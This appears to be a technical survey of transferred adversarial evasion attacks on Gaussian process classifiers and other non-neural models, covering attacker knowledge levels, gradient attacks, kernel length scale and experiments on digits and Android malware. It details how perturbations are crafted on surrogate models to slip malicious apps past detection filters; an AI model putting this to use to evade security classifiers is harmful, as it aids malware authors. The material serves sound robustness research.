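# Transferred Evasion Attacks on Gaussian Processes and Other Non-Neural Classifiers

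## What is a transferred evasion attack, and what is a Gaussian process classifier?

An evasion attack is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give it the wrong label. Malware filters are a natural place to meet one. Such a filter turns each file into a list of features, for example the permissions a program requests, computes a score from them, and blocks the file if the score falls on the wrong side of zero. Someone who wants to get a malicious program past the filter usually cannot read its code or see its score. They can edit the program, though, perhaps by adding instructions that never run. If the edited file still does its damage and the filter now lets it through, the evasion has worked. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the stakes bluntly: an attacker who manages this with slight edits has defeated the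 filter's whole purpose. (Tampering with the data on which the filter trains is a different attack, known as poisoning.)

An attacker who cannot inspect the filter can train a substitute, the *surrogate*, and find an edit that makes it misclassify a file. They then send the edited file to the real filter, the *target*, hoping that it misclassifies the file too. This is called a transferred attack, and it works surprisingly often, even when the surrogate and target are quite different kinds of model.

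How often a transferred attack succeeds depends in part on the shape of the target's *decision function*, the real-valued score whose sign determines the label. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the label changes. The *input gradient* is the rate at which the score changes as the input changes. Its size is the function's steepness, and curvature is how fast the gradient changes from one input to another. In most classifiers, researchers can adjust these properties only indirectly. In a Gaussian process classifier, one setting, the length scale, controls them, which is why this fairly old model has become a test bed for studying how they affect transfer.

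### What the attacker knows

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, sort attackers by which of four things they know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A separate column here shows whether the attacker can send inputs to the target and read its outputs, because that is access rather than knowledge.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Learned parameters | Can query the target |
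|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known | no need |
| Query-based | usually unknown | known | usually unknown | unknown | yes |
| Transferred, data known | known | known | unknown | unknown | no |
| Transferred, data unknown | a similar sample at best | known | unknown | unknown | no |

The white-box attacker is the worst case, so it is the usual benchmark. The query-based attacker corresponds to the "oracle" adversary described by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They compare this adversary to a cryptanalyst who chooses which plaintexts to encrypt, and note that limiting the number of queries weakens it.

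The label "black-box" is ambiguous because it covers several rows. Demontis and colleagues use it for the bottom row, where the attacker knows the features, collects a stand-in dataset and has no query access. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) considers transfer attackers who know more, namely the training set and the rough architecture of the target. A success rate reported for "black-box attacks" therefore means little unless the report specifies which kind of attacker was tested.

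The central case here is the third row, where the attacker has the data but not the model. It comes from *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2018), the main experimental study of transferred attacks on Gaussian process classifiers with different length scales. In this preprint, the attacker has full knowledge of the data but only black-box access to the model. In the conference version with the same title (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2021), however, the attacker knows the features but neither the training data nor the algorithm. Both versions use deep neural networks, a linear support vector machine and a substitute Gaussian process classifier as surrogates. A surrogate trained on the target's own data will probably resemble the target more than one trained on a fresh sample, so if the preprint's description is correct, the success rates are closer to an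 upper limit for transferred attacks.

### How the attacks work

The literature mostly uses three measures of how small a change is, which Carlini and Wagner define. The $L_0$ distance counts how many features differ. The $L_2$ distance is Euclidean distance, which can stay low when many features each change a little. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel of an image as long as none changes by more than the limit. $L_0$ suits malware, where features are often just present or absent. None of the three perfectly measures what a person would notice.

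The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss $J$ (its penalty for getting the true label $y$ wrong) with respect to the input $x$, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

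$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is a one-step attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$. It looks too crude to work, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why it does. If the score is linear with $n$ weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The change to any one feature stays at $\varepsilon$ while the effect on the score grows with the number of features. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, a logistic regression model with a 1.6% error rate went to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. For logistic regression the step is in fact the most damaging one the budget permits. When the score bends, that guarantee goes: the gradient at the starting point describes only the immediate neighbourhood, and a full step may land somewhere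 quite different from what it predicted.

Projected gradient descent is the natural fix. The attacker takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats, moving the input back to the nearest permitted point whenever it exceeds the budget. Mądry and colleagues use the $L_\infty$ version. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better. Their evidence comes from neural networks, so it is unclear how far it applies to other classifiers. Demontis and colleagues use a similar method that chooses the length of each step by a line search.

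The Jacobian saliency method of Papernot and colleagues keeps $L_0$ small instead. It needs the derivative of every class's output with respect to every feature (the Jacobian matrix). The attacker uses these derivatives to rank the features. A feature ranks high if raising it would increase the output for the target class and lower the total for all the others. The attacker changes the top-ranked feature, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the label flips or the number of changed features reaches a cap. For digit images, Papernot and colleagues had to rank pairs of pixels because very few single pixels met both conditions. They reached the target label 97% of the time and altered about 4% of the pixels on average. The method counts as an optimised attack because it searches over many steps, but it is greedy and never reverses an earlier change.

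Carlini and Wagner's attacks are the most heavily optimised of the set. The $L_2$ version looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The second term penalises any input that the model does not place in class $t$, and the attacker searches for the smallest penalty weight $c$ that still produces a successful attack. The $L_0$ version runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until the attack fails. For $L_\infty$, the attacker penalises any change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold.

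In Carlini and Wagner's own comparison on digit images, with randomly chosen wrong labels as targets, the extra work led to smaller changes. Their $L_0$ attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two variants of the saliency method. Their $L_\infty$ attack always reached the chosen label, with an average change of 0.16. The fast gradient sign method reached it in 42% of cases, with an average change of 0.26 when it succeeded.

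These figures are for white-box attacks, and a small change may not be an advantage when an attack is meant for another model. An example with the smallest possible change stops just past the surrogate's boundary, so the attack fails if the target's boundary lies a little further out. Demontis and colleagues therefore separate *minimum-distance* attacks from *maximum-confidence* attacks, which use all of the allowed perturbation to push the input as deep into the wrong class as they can. They regard it as widely accepted that maximum-confidence attacks transfer better. The constant $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's formula controls the same trade-off, with a larger value requiring a wider margin, and their standard setting is zero.

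These attacks require a gradient, but the classifier doesn't have to be a neural network. Grosse and colleagues use versions of the fast gradient sign method and the saliency method that work directly on a Gaussian process, and an attack on linear support vector machines. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so an attacker has to use a differentiable surrogate or a different kind of search.

### The Gaussian process classifier

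The model begins with a *kernel*, a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice, which the experiments of Grosse and colleagues share, is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, write it as

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Similarity is greatest when the two inputs coincide and fades towards zero with distance. The length scale $\ell$ fixes how quickly it fades, and $\sigma_f$ sets the overall size of the function. (The preprint by Grosse and colleagues prints this formula with the length scale in the numerator, which would make a larger value *shorten* a training point's reach. Their discussion treats a small length scale as the local one, as is usual.)

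A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite set of inputs, the function's values have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel supplies the covariances. In regression, where the training outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are real numbers with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, conditioning on the data gives another Gaussian process in closed form. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out the formulas. With a prior mean of zero, the predicted mean and variance at a new input $x$ are

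$$\bar m(x) = \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),$$

$$\bar v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(x).$$

The matrix $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds the similarities among the training points, and the vector $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ holds the similarities between $x$ and each of them. The mean is therefore a weighted sum over the training set, in which each point raises or lowers the prediction in proportion to its weight $\alpha_i$ and its similarity to $x$. The variance falls below its prior value where there are training points nearby, and it depends on the locations of those points but not on their outputs.

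Classification takes two further steps. First, because the labels are now $+1$ and $-1$, the Gaussian process describes a hidden score, the *latent function*, and a *link function* converts that score into a probability between 0 and 1. The logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-t})$ is a common choice. Second, the latent function's distribution given the data has to be approximated, because these labels are not Gaussian observations and the exact distribution no longer has a closed form. The *Laplace approximation* finds the most probable latent values at the training points and fits a Gaussian around that peak, using the second derivatives there to set the spread. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, combined it with the logistic link. Grosse and colleagues also use it, although their preprint misleadingly attaches its name to the link function.

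After the approximation, the latent mean at a new input is again $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, with different weights, and the variance is again explicit. The classifier averages the link function over the Gaussian with this mean and variance to get a probability. Because the Gaussian and the link are both symmetric, that probability exceeds one half exactly when the latent mean is positive. The latent mean is therefore the decision function, and the variance affects only the classifier's confidence.

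Nickisch and Rasmussen compared several approximations and found that expectation propagation is almost always preferable to Laplace unless computing time is very tight. Kuss and Rasmussen had already found it superior in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*. This is a reason for some caution when an argument relies on the confidence of a classifier that uses Laplace, and not just on its labels.

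### The link to other kernel methods

Kernel ridge regression arrives at the same function with no probability in it. It looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where the norm, which comes from the kernel, is larger for rougher functions, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily roughness counts. The solution is $\mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+n\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$. This is the Gaussian process regression mean, provided that $\lambda = \sigma^2/n$, as Kanagawa and colleagues show. Any theorem about the steepness or robustness of kernel ridge regression is then also a theorem about the mean of a Gaussian process.

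The match is looser for the classifier. The peak that the Laplace approximation finds minimises a logistic loss plus the same kind of roughness penalty, while a support vector machine uses a different loss. All of these models produce weighted sums of kernels, but with different weights. Grosse and colleagues formally analyse the regression model, arguing that when its mean favours one class, the classifier will too. This is a sensible working assumption, but the two models are not exactly equivalent.

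They give two reasons for studying attacks on Gaussian process classifiers. First, once training is over, the prediction is an explicit formula in the training data and a few settings, so one can reason about it directly. This is much harder with a deep network, whose weights depend heavily on chance. Second, a researcher can set the length scale, which affects the shape of the decision function, before training and keep it fixed. In other models, that shape tends to be a by-product of regularisation or of some defence, and it is hard to change without changing other things as well.

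The explicit formula also makes the grid of attacker knowledge more precise. An attacker who knows a neural network's training data and algorithm still doesn't know its millions of weights. In a Gaussian process, the data and kernel settings determine the weights $\alpha_i$, so two runs with the same data and settings give the same classifier. The attacker in the central case already has the data and is missing only the type of model, the kernel and a few numbers, most importantly the length scale.

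Gaussian process classifiers scale poorly to large training sets because their formulas require inverting a matrix with one row for every training point. Grosse and colleagues trained theirs on between 500 and 1,500 examples, always with two classes.

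## How does the length scale shape a Gaussian process's decision function?

Each training point adds a bump to the latent mean, and the length scale sets the width of every bump. With $\sigma_f$ fixed at 1, the formulas to differentiate are

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),\qquad m(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

### The slope and curvature of one bump

Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of $-(x-x_i)/\ell^2$, which gives the input gradient. Differentiating again, with the product rule, gives the matrix of second derivatives, known as the Hessian:

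$$\nabla m(x) = -\frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x-x_i)\,k(x,x_i),$$

$$\nabla^2 m(x) = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_i \alpha_i\left[\frac{(x-x_i)(x-x_i)^\top}{\ell^2}-\mathbf{I}\right]k(x,x_i).$$

At distance $r$ from a single training point with a weight of 1, the steepness of the bump is $(r/\ell^2)\,e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$. The derivative of this with respect to $r$ has the same sign as $1-r^2/\ell^2$, so the bump is steepest at $r=\ell$, where its steepness is $e^{-1/2}/\ell$, or about $0.61/\ell$. At $r=3\ell$, the steepness is about 5% of that maximum.

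At the training point, which is the top of the bump, the slope is zero and the curvature is strongest, at $-1/\ell^2$ in every direction. Halving the length scale therefore quadruples the strongest curvature. It also doubles the steepest slope, which occurs away from the training point.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, also relate the length scale to how often a function crosses zero. In one dimension, a function drawn from the prior crosses zero going upward once every $2\pi\ell$ on average. They note that this kernel is infinitely differentiable, which is why the Hessian exists everywhere. The related Matérn family includes rougher kernels, and the roughest produces a decision function with a kink at each training point.

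One bump is a poor guide to the whole sum, though, because the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the length scale too.

### Two training points, two length scales

Suppose there are just two training points on a line, one at $-1$ with label $-1$ and one at $+1$ with label $+1$. Use the regression mean without noise, which has to pass through both labels. The similarity between the two points is $c=e^{-2/\ell^2}$, and solving for the weights gives

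$$m(x)=\frac{k(x,1)-k(x,-1)}{1-c}.$$

(A Laplace classifier trained on the same two points has the same function, but with a different constant factor.) At $\ell=0.5$ the bumps barely overlap and the weights are almost exactly $\pm1$. At $\ell=2$ they overlap heavily and partly cancel, so the weights must grow to $\pm2.54$ for the function to match the labels.

| | $\ell=0.5$ | $\ell=2$ |
|---|---|---|
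| Decision boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at the boundary | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Slope at the training point $+1$ | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Second derivative at $+1$ | −4.02 | −0.64 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Score at $x=3$ | 0.0003 | 1.20 |

At the boundary, the $\ell=0.5$ function is slightly less steep than the one with the longer length scale, although the slope of a single bump would suggest that it is four times as steep. Both functions must rise from $-1$ to $+1$ over a distance of 2, so their average slope between the training points is 1 whatever the length scale. The length scale determines where the rise happens. The function with the short length scale rises mostly in the middle and levels off before it reaches the training points, while the other is still rising as it passes $+1$ and peaks near $x=2.1$. As $\ell$ grows, the function approaches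 the straight line $m(x)=x$.

For an attacker who starts at $+1$, the smallest successful change is a step of just over 1 to the left at both length scales. The two functions have the same sign at every $x$, so they assign identical labels everywhere. An attacker who relies on the slope would estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing the score by the slope, which gives the distance at which a straight line would reach zero. At $+1$ this estimate is about 1.3 for $\ell=2$, which is fairly close, but about 372 for $\ell=0.5$, because the function with the shorter length scale is nearly flat around the training point.

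Beyond the training data, the classifier with the longer length scale is more confident. At $x=3$, its score is higher than at the training point itself, although there is no example within two units. The short-length-scale score is close to zero, so that classifier favors neither class. Grosse and colleagues show the same contrast in two dimensions on the "two moons" data, a pair of interleaved crescents, using length scales that differ by a factor of 12. The classifier with the longer one is confident in areas with no training data. This confidence eventually fades (at $x=5$ the score for $\ell=2$ is 0.32), but only after a few length scales.

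For both functions, the score at $x=3$ also falls as $x$ increases, so an attacker who follows the gradient downhill moves away from the boundary, and the score keeps shrinking without ever changing sign. The score starts to fall just past the training point when $\ell=0.5$, and at about $x=2.1$ when $\ell=2$. *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, a demonstration notebook for a library of attacks, shows gradient attacks moving away from the boundary in this way at a length scale of 0.4, which is a case of gradient masking.

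### What "curvature" means

Papers on this subject use the word "curvature" for at least three different properties. Grosse and colleagues mostly mean steepness. They write of "steep curvature" and treat the curvature of the decision function as the gradient of the kernel. Treating steepness and curvature as the same does little harm for a single bump, since a shorter length scale raises the maximum of both. It is badly misleading in the two-point example, where the $\ell=0.5$ function is almost level at $+1$ but six times as curved there as the other function.

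Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, mean second derivatives, specifically the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. They approximate the loss near an input by a quadratic and ask for the smallest Euclidean change $r^*$ that pushes it over the threshold for misclassification. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the current loss and that threshold, $g$ the gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue, which they assume is not negative. Then

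$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu\Delta}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

The right-hand side falls if either the steepness or the curvature rises while the other stays fixed. In one dimension the bound is exact for a quadratic, so we can try it on the example by treating $-m$ as the loss. Starting at $+1$, it puts the boundary at a distance of 0.70 for $\ell=0.5$ and 0.94 for $\ell=2$. The true distance is 1 in both cases, so the estimate for $\ell=0.5$ is much closer than the 372 obtained from the slope alone. An attacker who accounts for curvature can therefore find a boundary that an attacker using only the slope would miss.

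Curvature in this sense also affects how much an attacker gains from taking many steps. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on adversarial photographs, its curvature dropped, and the gap between its accuracy against one-step and 20-step attacks shrank from 38 percentage points to 4.

Multiplying the score by ten makes the raw Hessian ten times larger, which is a drawback when using it to measure curvature. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, so a steep but nearly linear model counts as having low curvature. At $+1$, this ratio is about 1,500 for the short length scale and 0.8 for the long one.

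*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses principal curvatures to measure how much a decision boundary bends. The boundary is the surface on which two classes score equally, and its principal curvatures describe how quickly it turns away from its tangent plane in each direction. Up to a sign, they are the second derivatives of the score along the surface, divided by the slope across it.

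A very curved decision function can have a flat boundary. With two training points, one from each class, the boundary is the set of inputs equally far from both, which is flat at every length scale and in any number of dimensions. With more training points, the length scale affects the boundary's shape. When the length scale is very short, the nearest training point outweighs all the rest, and the boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, as in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

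### Why regularisation is a different control

A long length scale and heavy regularisation both make a function smoother, but they change it in different ways. In the example, adding a noise variance $\sigma^2$, which is equivalent to a ridge penalty, changes the weights to $\pm1/(1-c+\sigma^2)$. This shrinks the whole function by a constant factor but leaves the width of the bumps and the position of the boundary unchanged. With $\sigma^2=0.5$, the slopes at the boundary fall to 0.72 for $\ell=0.5$ and 0.49 for $\ell=2$, while the scores at $x=3$ fall to 0.0002 and 0.53. No value of $\sigma^2$ would make the short-length-scale function extrapolate, or make the long one level off at its training points.

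On a larger training set, the shrinkage is uneven. The penalty mostly damps patterns that the kernel can produce only with large weights, such as labels that alternate between close neighbours, so the boundary may move. Kanagawa and colleagues observe that assuming noise amounts to assuming the underlying function is smoother than the data.

The two controls can also substitute for each other when fitted together, because scattered data can be explained either by a wiggly function with little noise or by a smooth function with a lot of noise. The usual way to choose between these explanations is to compare their marginal likelihoods. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the training outputs after averaging over all the functions it allows. *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) shows that shortening the length scale can produce an almost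 exact fit without maximising the marginal likelihood.

The classifier has no noise variance, so the kernel's overall size $\sigma_f$ controls regularisation instead, with larger values making it weaker. Grosse and colleagues fixed the length scale in advance but let training adjust the kernel variance. This slightly complicates their experiments, because the classifiers with short and long length scales may also differ in regularisation.

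There is some direct evidence that the length scale and the ridge penalty affect robustness differently. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* and found that shorter length scales made kernel classifiers more robust. The ridge penalty had little effect until it was very large, when it improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy.

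### What counts as short?

A length scale can only be interpreted relative to the units of the input. The kernel depends only on distance divided by $\ell$, so a classifier with $\ell=1$ on pixels from 0 to 1 is identical to one with $\ell=255$ on pixels from 0 to 255. *Gaussian Processes and Kernels*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives the rule of thumb that a good length scale is often comparable to the range of a feature, because many functions have few turning points.

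The number of features matters just as much. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, stress that the distance between random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the dimension $D$. The squared distance averages $D/6$, so at $\ell=0.5$ the similarity of a typical pair is roughly $e^{-D/3}$, which is 0.72 in one dimension and 0.0003 in 24. In 24 dimensions, they found that even 5,000 points left the matrix of similarities almost indistinguishable from the identity matrix, so each training point is informative about little except itself. They propose favouring longer length scales as the dimension rises.

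This helps make sense of the experiments of Grosse and colleagues, where $\ell=8$ is the long setting for handwritten digits (against 1) but the short setting for photographs of house numbers (against 16). A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has about four times as many inputs as a digit image of 28 by 28. If both kinds of image were spread evenly over their cubes, distances between photographs would be about twice as large, so a length scale of 16 for the photographs would correspond to 8 for the digits. Real images are not spread evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason not to compare length scales directly across datasets.

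Training does not always correct a bad choice of length scale. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the gradient with respect to the length scale. In high dimensions, when the length scale starts at 0.5, this gradient becomes too small for the computer to use, so the length scale stays roughly where it began. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that this happens even in low dimensions if the starting value is short enough.

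The distance an attack moves an input also depends on the input's dimension. On a digit image of 784 pixels, a fast gradient sign step with $\varepsilon=0.25$ can cover a Euclidean distance of 7, which is seven length scales when $\ell=1$ and less than one when $\ell=8$. The gradient at the starting point is therefore a reasonable guide to the decision function's value after the step when $\ell=8$, but almost no guide when $\ell=1$.

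## Why does an example crafted on one model fool another?

A step that raises the surrogate's loss also changes the target's loss, by an amount that depends on how closely the two models' input gradients agree. Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for this by measuring how well an attack transfers as the target's loss on the altered input, then approximating that loss as a linear function of the change to the input.

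### The loss increase on the target

Let $L$ be the target's loss at the original input and $\hat L$ the surrogate's. A small change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta^\top\nabla L$. The attacker cannot compute $\nabla L$, so they choose the change that is best against the surrogate. With a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$, that is a full step along the surrogate's gradient:

$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat L}{\|\nabla\hat L\|}.$$

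Substituting this into the target's approximate loss gives

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat L^\top\nabla L}{\|\nabla\hat L\|} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The transferred loss increase is therefore the budget times the size of the target's gradient times the gradient alignment. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels, so only its direction matters. Since a cosine is never more than 1, the increase is at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|$, which is what a white-box attacker gains by stepping along the target's own gradient.

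Suppose the target's gradient is $(3,4)$, with length 5, and the surrogate's gradient points along $(1,0)$. With a budget of 0.5, the white-box attack raises the loss by $0.5\times5=2.5$. The transferred attack raises it by $0.5\times3=1.5$, which is $3/5$ as much, because the alignment between the gradients is $3/5$.

Other budgets work in much the same way. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the best change against the surrogate is the fast gradient sign step. Under an $L_1$ limit, which caps the total change across all features, the attacker uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient. In both cases, the ratio of transferred to white-box increase still measures agreement between the gradients, but it is no longer exactly a cosine.

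Demontis and colleagues use three measures:

$$S=\|\nabla L\|,\qquad R=\cos\theta,\qquad V=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L\big]^2.$$

$S$ is the size of the target's gradient and $R$ is the alignment. $V$ is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attacked input when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different data samples, and it does not appear in the formula. If $V$ is large, the peaks in the loss that the attacker finds on one surrogate may be absent from another, and probably from the target as well.

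They define the attacker's loss as minus the true label times the score, so $S$ is the steepness of the decision function. This makes $S$ hard to compare between algorithms, because rescaling a score changes $S$ without changing any labels. An attack flips the label only if it increases the loss by more than the input's original margin. In their experiments on digits, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients, but a ridge classifier was easier to fool.

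### Where curvature comes in

The straight-line approximation ignores curvature. The next term in the expansion restores it:

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,u^\top\nabla L+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,u^\top H u,$$

where $u$ is the direction of the step and $H$ is the Hessian of the target's loss. In the example, suppose the curvature $u^\top Hu$ along $(1,0)$ is $-8$. The extra term is $\tfrac12\times0.25\times(-8)=-1$, and the transferred increase drops from 1.5 to 0.5. With a curvature of $+8$ it rises to 2.5, which equals the first-order limit, and any stronger upward curvature would take it past the limit. The limit is a bound on the linearised loss, and the real loss can break it.

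The extra term grows with the square of the budget, so it matters much less for small changes. At a budget of 0.05, the first-order increase is 0.15 and the correction is only 0.01 either way. Demontis and colleagues note that the linear approximation can also hold for larger changes if the function has little curvature, for example because of strong regularisation. The approximation fails badly in the earlier two-point example with a length scale of 0.5, where the score is nearly flat at the training point and then drops steeply.

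### The experiments on digits and malware

To test the account, Demontis and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s: linear support vector machines, support vector machines with an RBF kernel, logistic classifiers, ridge classifiers, and small neural networks. Each had a "high-complexity" version with weak regularisation and a "low-complexity" version with strong regularisation. For the linear support vector machine, the constant $C$, which is larger when regularisation is weaker, was 100 in the high-complexity version and 0.01 in the low-complexity version. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, with or without a penalty on the size of the weights. They also used two random forests, but only as targets.

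They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, attacked 1,000 test images, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits. They used Euclidean distance to limit how much an attack could change an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The white-box column below gives each model's error when it is the target. The other two columns give the average error across all twelve targets when the attacks were crafted on that model as the surrogate, which had either all of its 5,900 images or only 20% of them.

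| Model | Regularisation | White-box error, $\varepsilon=1$ | Transferred error, $\varepsilon=2$, all data | Transferred error, $\varepsilon=2$, 20% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | weak | 96% | 22% | 41% |
| Linear SVM | strong | 19% | 69% | 64% |
| RBF SVM | weak | 17% | 57% | 57% |
| RBF SVM | strong | 10% | 68% | 64% |
| Logistic | weak | 89% | 31% | 51% |
| Logistic | strong | 60% | 51% | 57% |
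| Ridge | weak | 100% | 21% | 18% |
| Ridge | strong | 83% | 43% | 39% |
| Neural network | weak | 31% | 56% | 55% |
| Neural network | strong | 21% | 66% | 58% |

In every pair, the strongly regularised model was harder to attack directly, was the better surrogate, and had smaller gradients. For the RBF support vector machine, Demontis and colleagues report an average gradient size of 0.08 with strong regularisation and 0.16 with weak regularisation.

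They tested both patterns for each algorithm with a binomial test, which counted how many of the ten repetitions went the same way. On the digits, every p-value was below 0.01, which requires all ten to agree. The patterns are therefore very stable on this dataset, although some of the differences are small. At $\varepsilon=1$, the budget used for the tests, the neural surrogates differed by only two percentage points (19% against 21%).

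Alignment predicted transfer success well. Across pairs of models, its correlation with the ratio of transferred to white-box error was 0.91. The reported correlation of 0.99 between alignment and the similarity of the two perturbations is weaker evidence than it looks, because each perturbation largely follows its own model's gradient.

The malware experiment used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Demontis and colleagues described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features and let the attacker add up to 30 of them but remove none, so that the malware would still work. They set each filter's threshold to wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate apps. With five added features, white-box attacks got 98% of malicious apps past the weakly regularised linear support vector machine and 27% past the strongly regularised one. With 30, attacks crafted on the weakly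 regularised model got an average of 43% past the targets, and those crafted on the strongly regularised model got 62% past. The binomial tests again supported both patterns, although for logistic and neural surrogates one repetition in ten had the opposite result. Alignment was less predictive here, with a correlation of 0.69.

A badly aligned surrogate can even help the defender. The strongly regularised RBF filter missed 8% of unaltered malware, but only 3% after an attacker added 30 features chosen on a weakly regularised ridge classifier. The alignment between the two models was 0.04.

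These experiments vary regularisation but not the length scale. Both RBF support vector machines for digits used $\gamma=0.01$, which in the usual convention corresponds to a length scale of about 7. The results therefore do not show what happens when the kernel becomes more local.

### How much is the training data worth?

Cutting the surrogate's data to a fifth, or 1,180 images, made little difference. Averaged over the ten digit surrogates, the transferred error at $\varepsilon=2$ was 50% with the smaller sample and 48% with the full one. On Drebin with 30 added features, both averages were about 52%. The weakly regularised linear and logistic surrogates produced more effective attacks on the digits with less data. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model and no query access if they can get a small amount of similar data.

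In the same experiments, having the target's exact data also helped the attacker a lot when the target had fitted the quirks of its sample, and fairly little otherwise. As with a Gaussian process, the data and settings fully determine the linear, logistic, ridge and RBF models, so an attacker who uses the right algorithm and settings on a fresh sample lacks only the target's own data. At $\varepsilon=2$, this attacker raised the error of the strongly regularised linear support vector machine to 70%, compared with 79% for the white-box attacker. On the weakly regularised version, the figures were 27% and 100%, in the same order. For the RBF models, they were 53% and 66% with strong regularisation, and 48% and 81% with weak.

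Knowing the target's algorithm can matter even less. A strongly regularised linear surrogate caused 50% error on the strongly regularised RBF target, compared with 53% for a surrogate of the same type as the target.

The attacker in the preprint by Grosse and colleagues has the target's data but not its algorithm. Demontis and colleagues did not test that combination, but their results suggest that sharing the target's data would help a smooth surrogate only slightly, since its gradients hardly depend on which sample it is trained on. A rough surrogate might gain more, but only if it fits the same quirks in the data as the target does.

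### Why smooth surrogates transfer better

The explanation Demontis and colleagues give is that strongly regularised models learn more stable functions, which approximate the target better. A simple calculation makes this more concrete. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part $s$ that all the models share and a part $n$ that comes from quirks of its own training sample. Suppose also that the quirks of different models are at right angles to each other and to $s$, which is plausible with hundreds of pixels. For gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the alignment is then

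$$R_{12}=\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}.$$

Two copies of model 1, trained on different samples, have alignment $\|s\|^2/\|g_1\|^2$. The alignment between two different models should therefore be the geometric mean of their alignments with copies of themselves trained on different samples.

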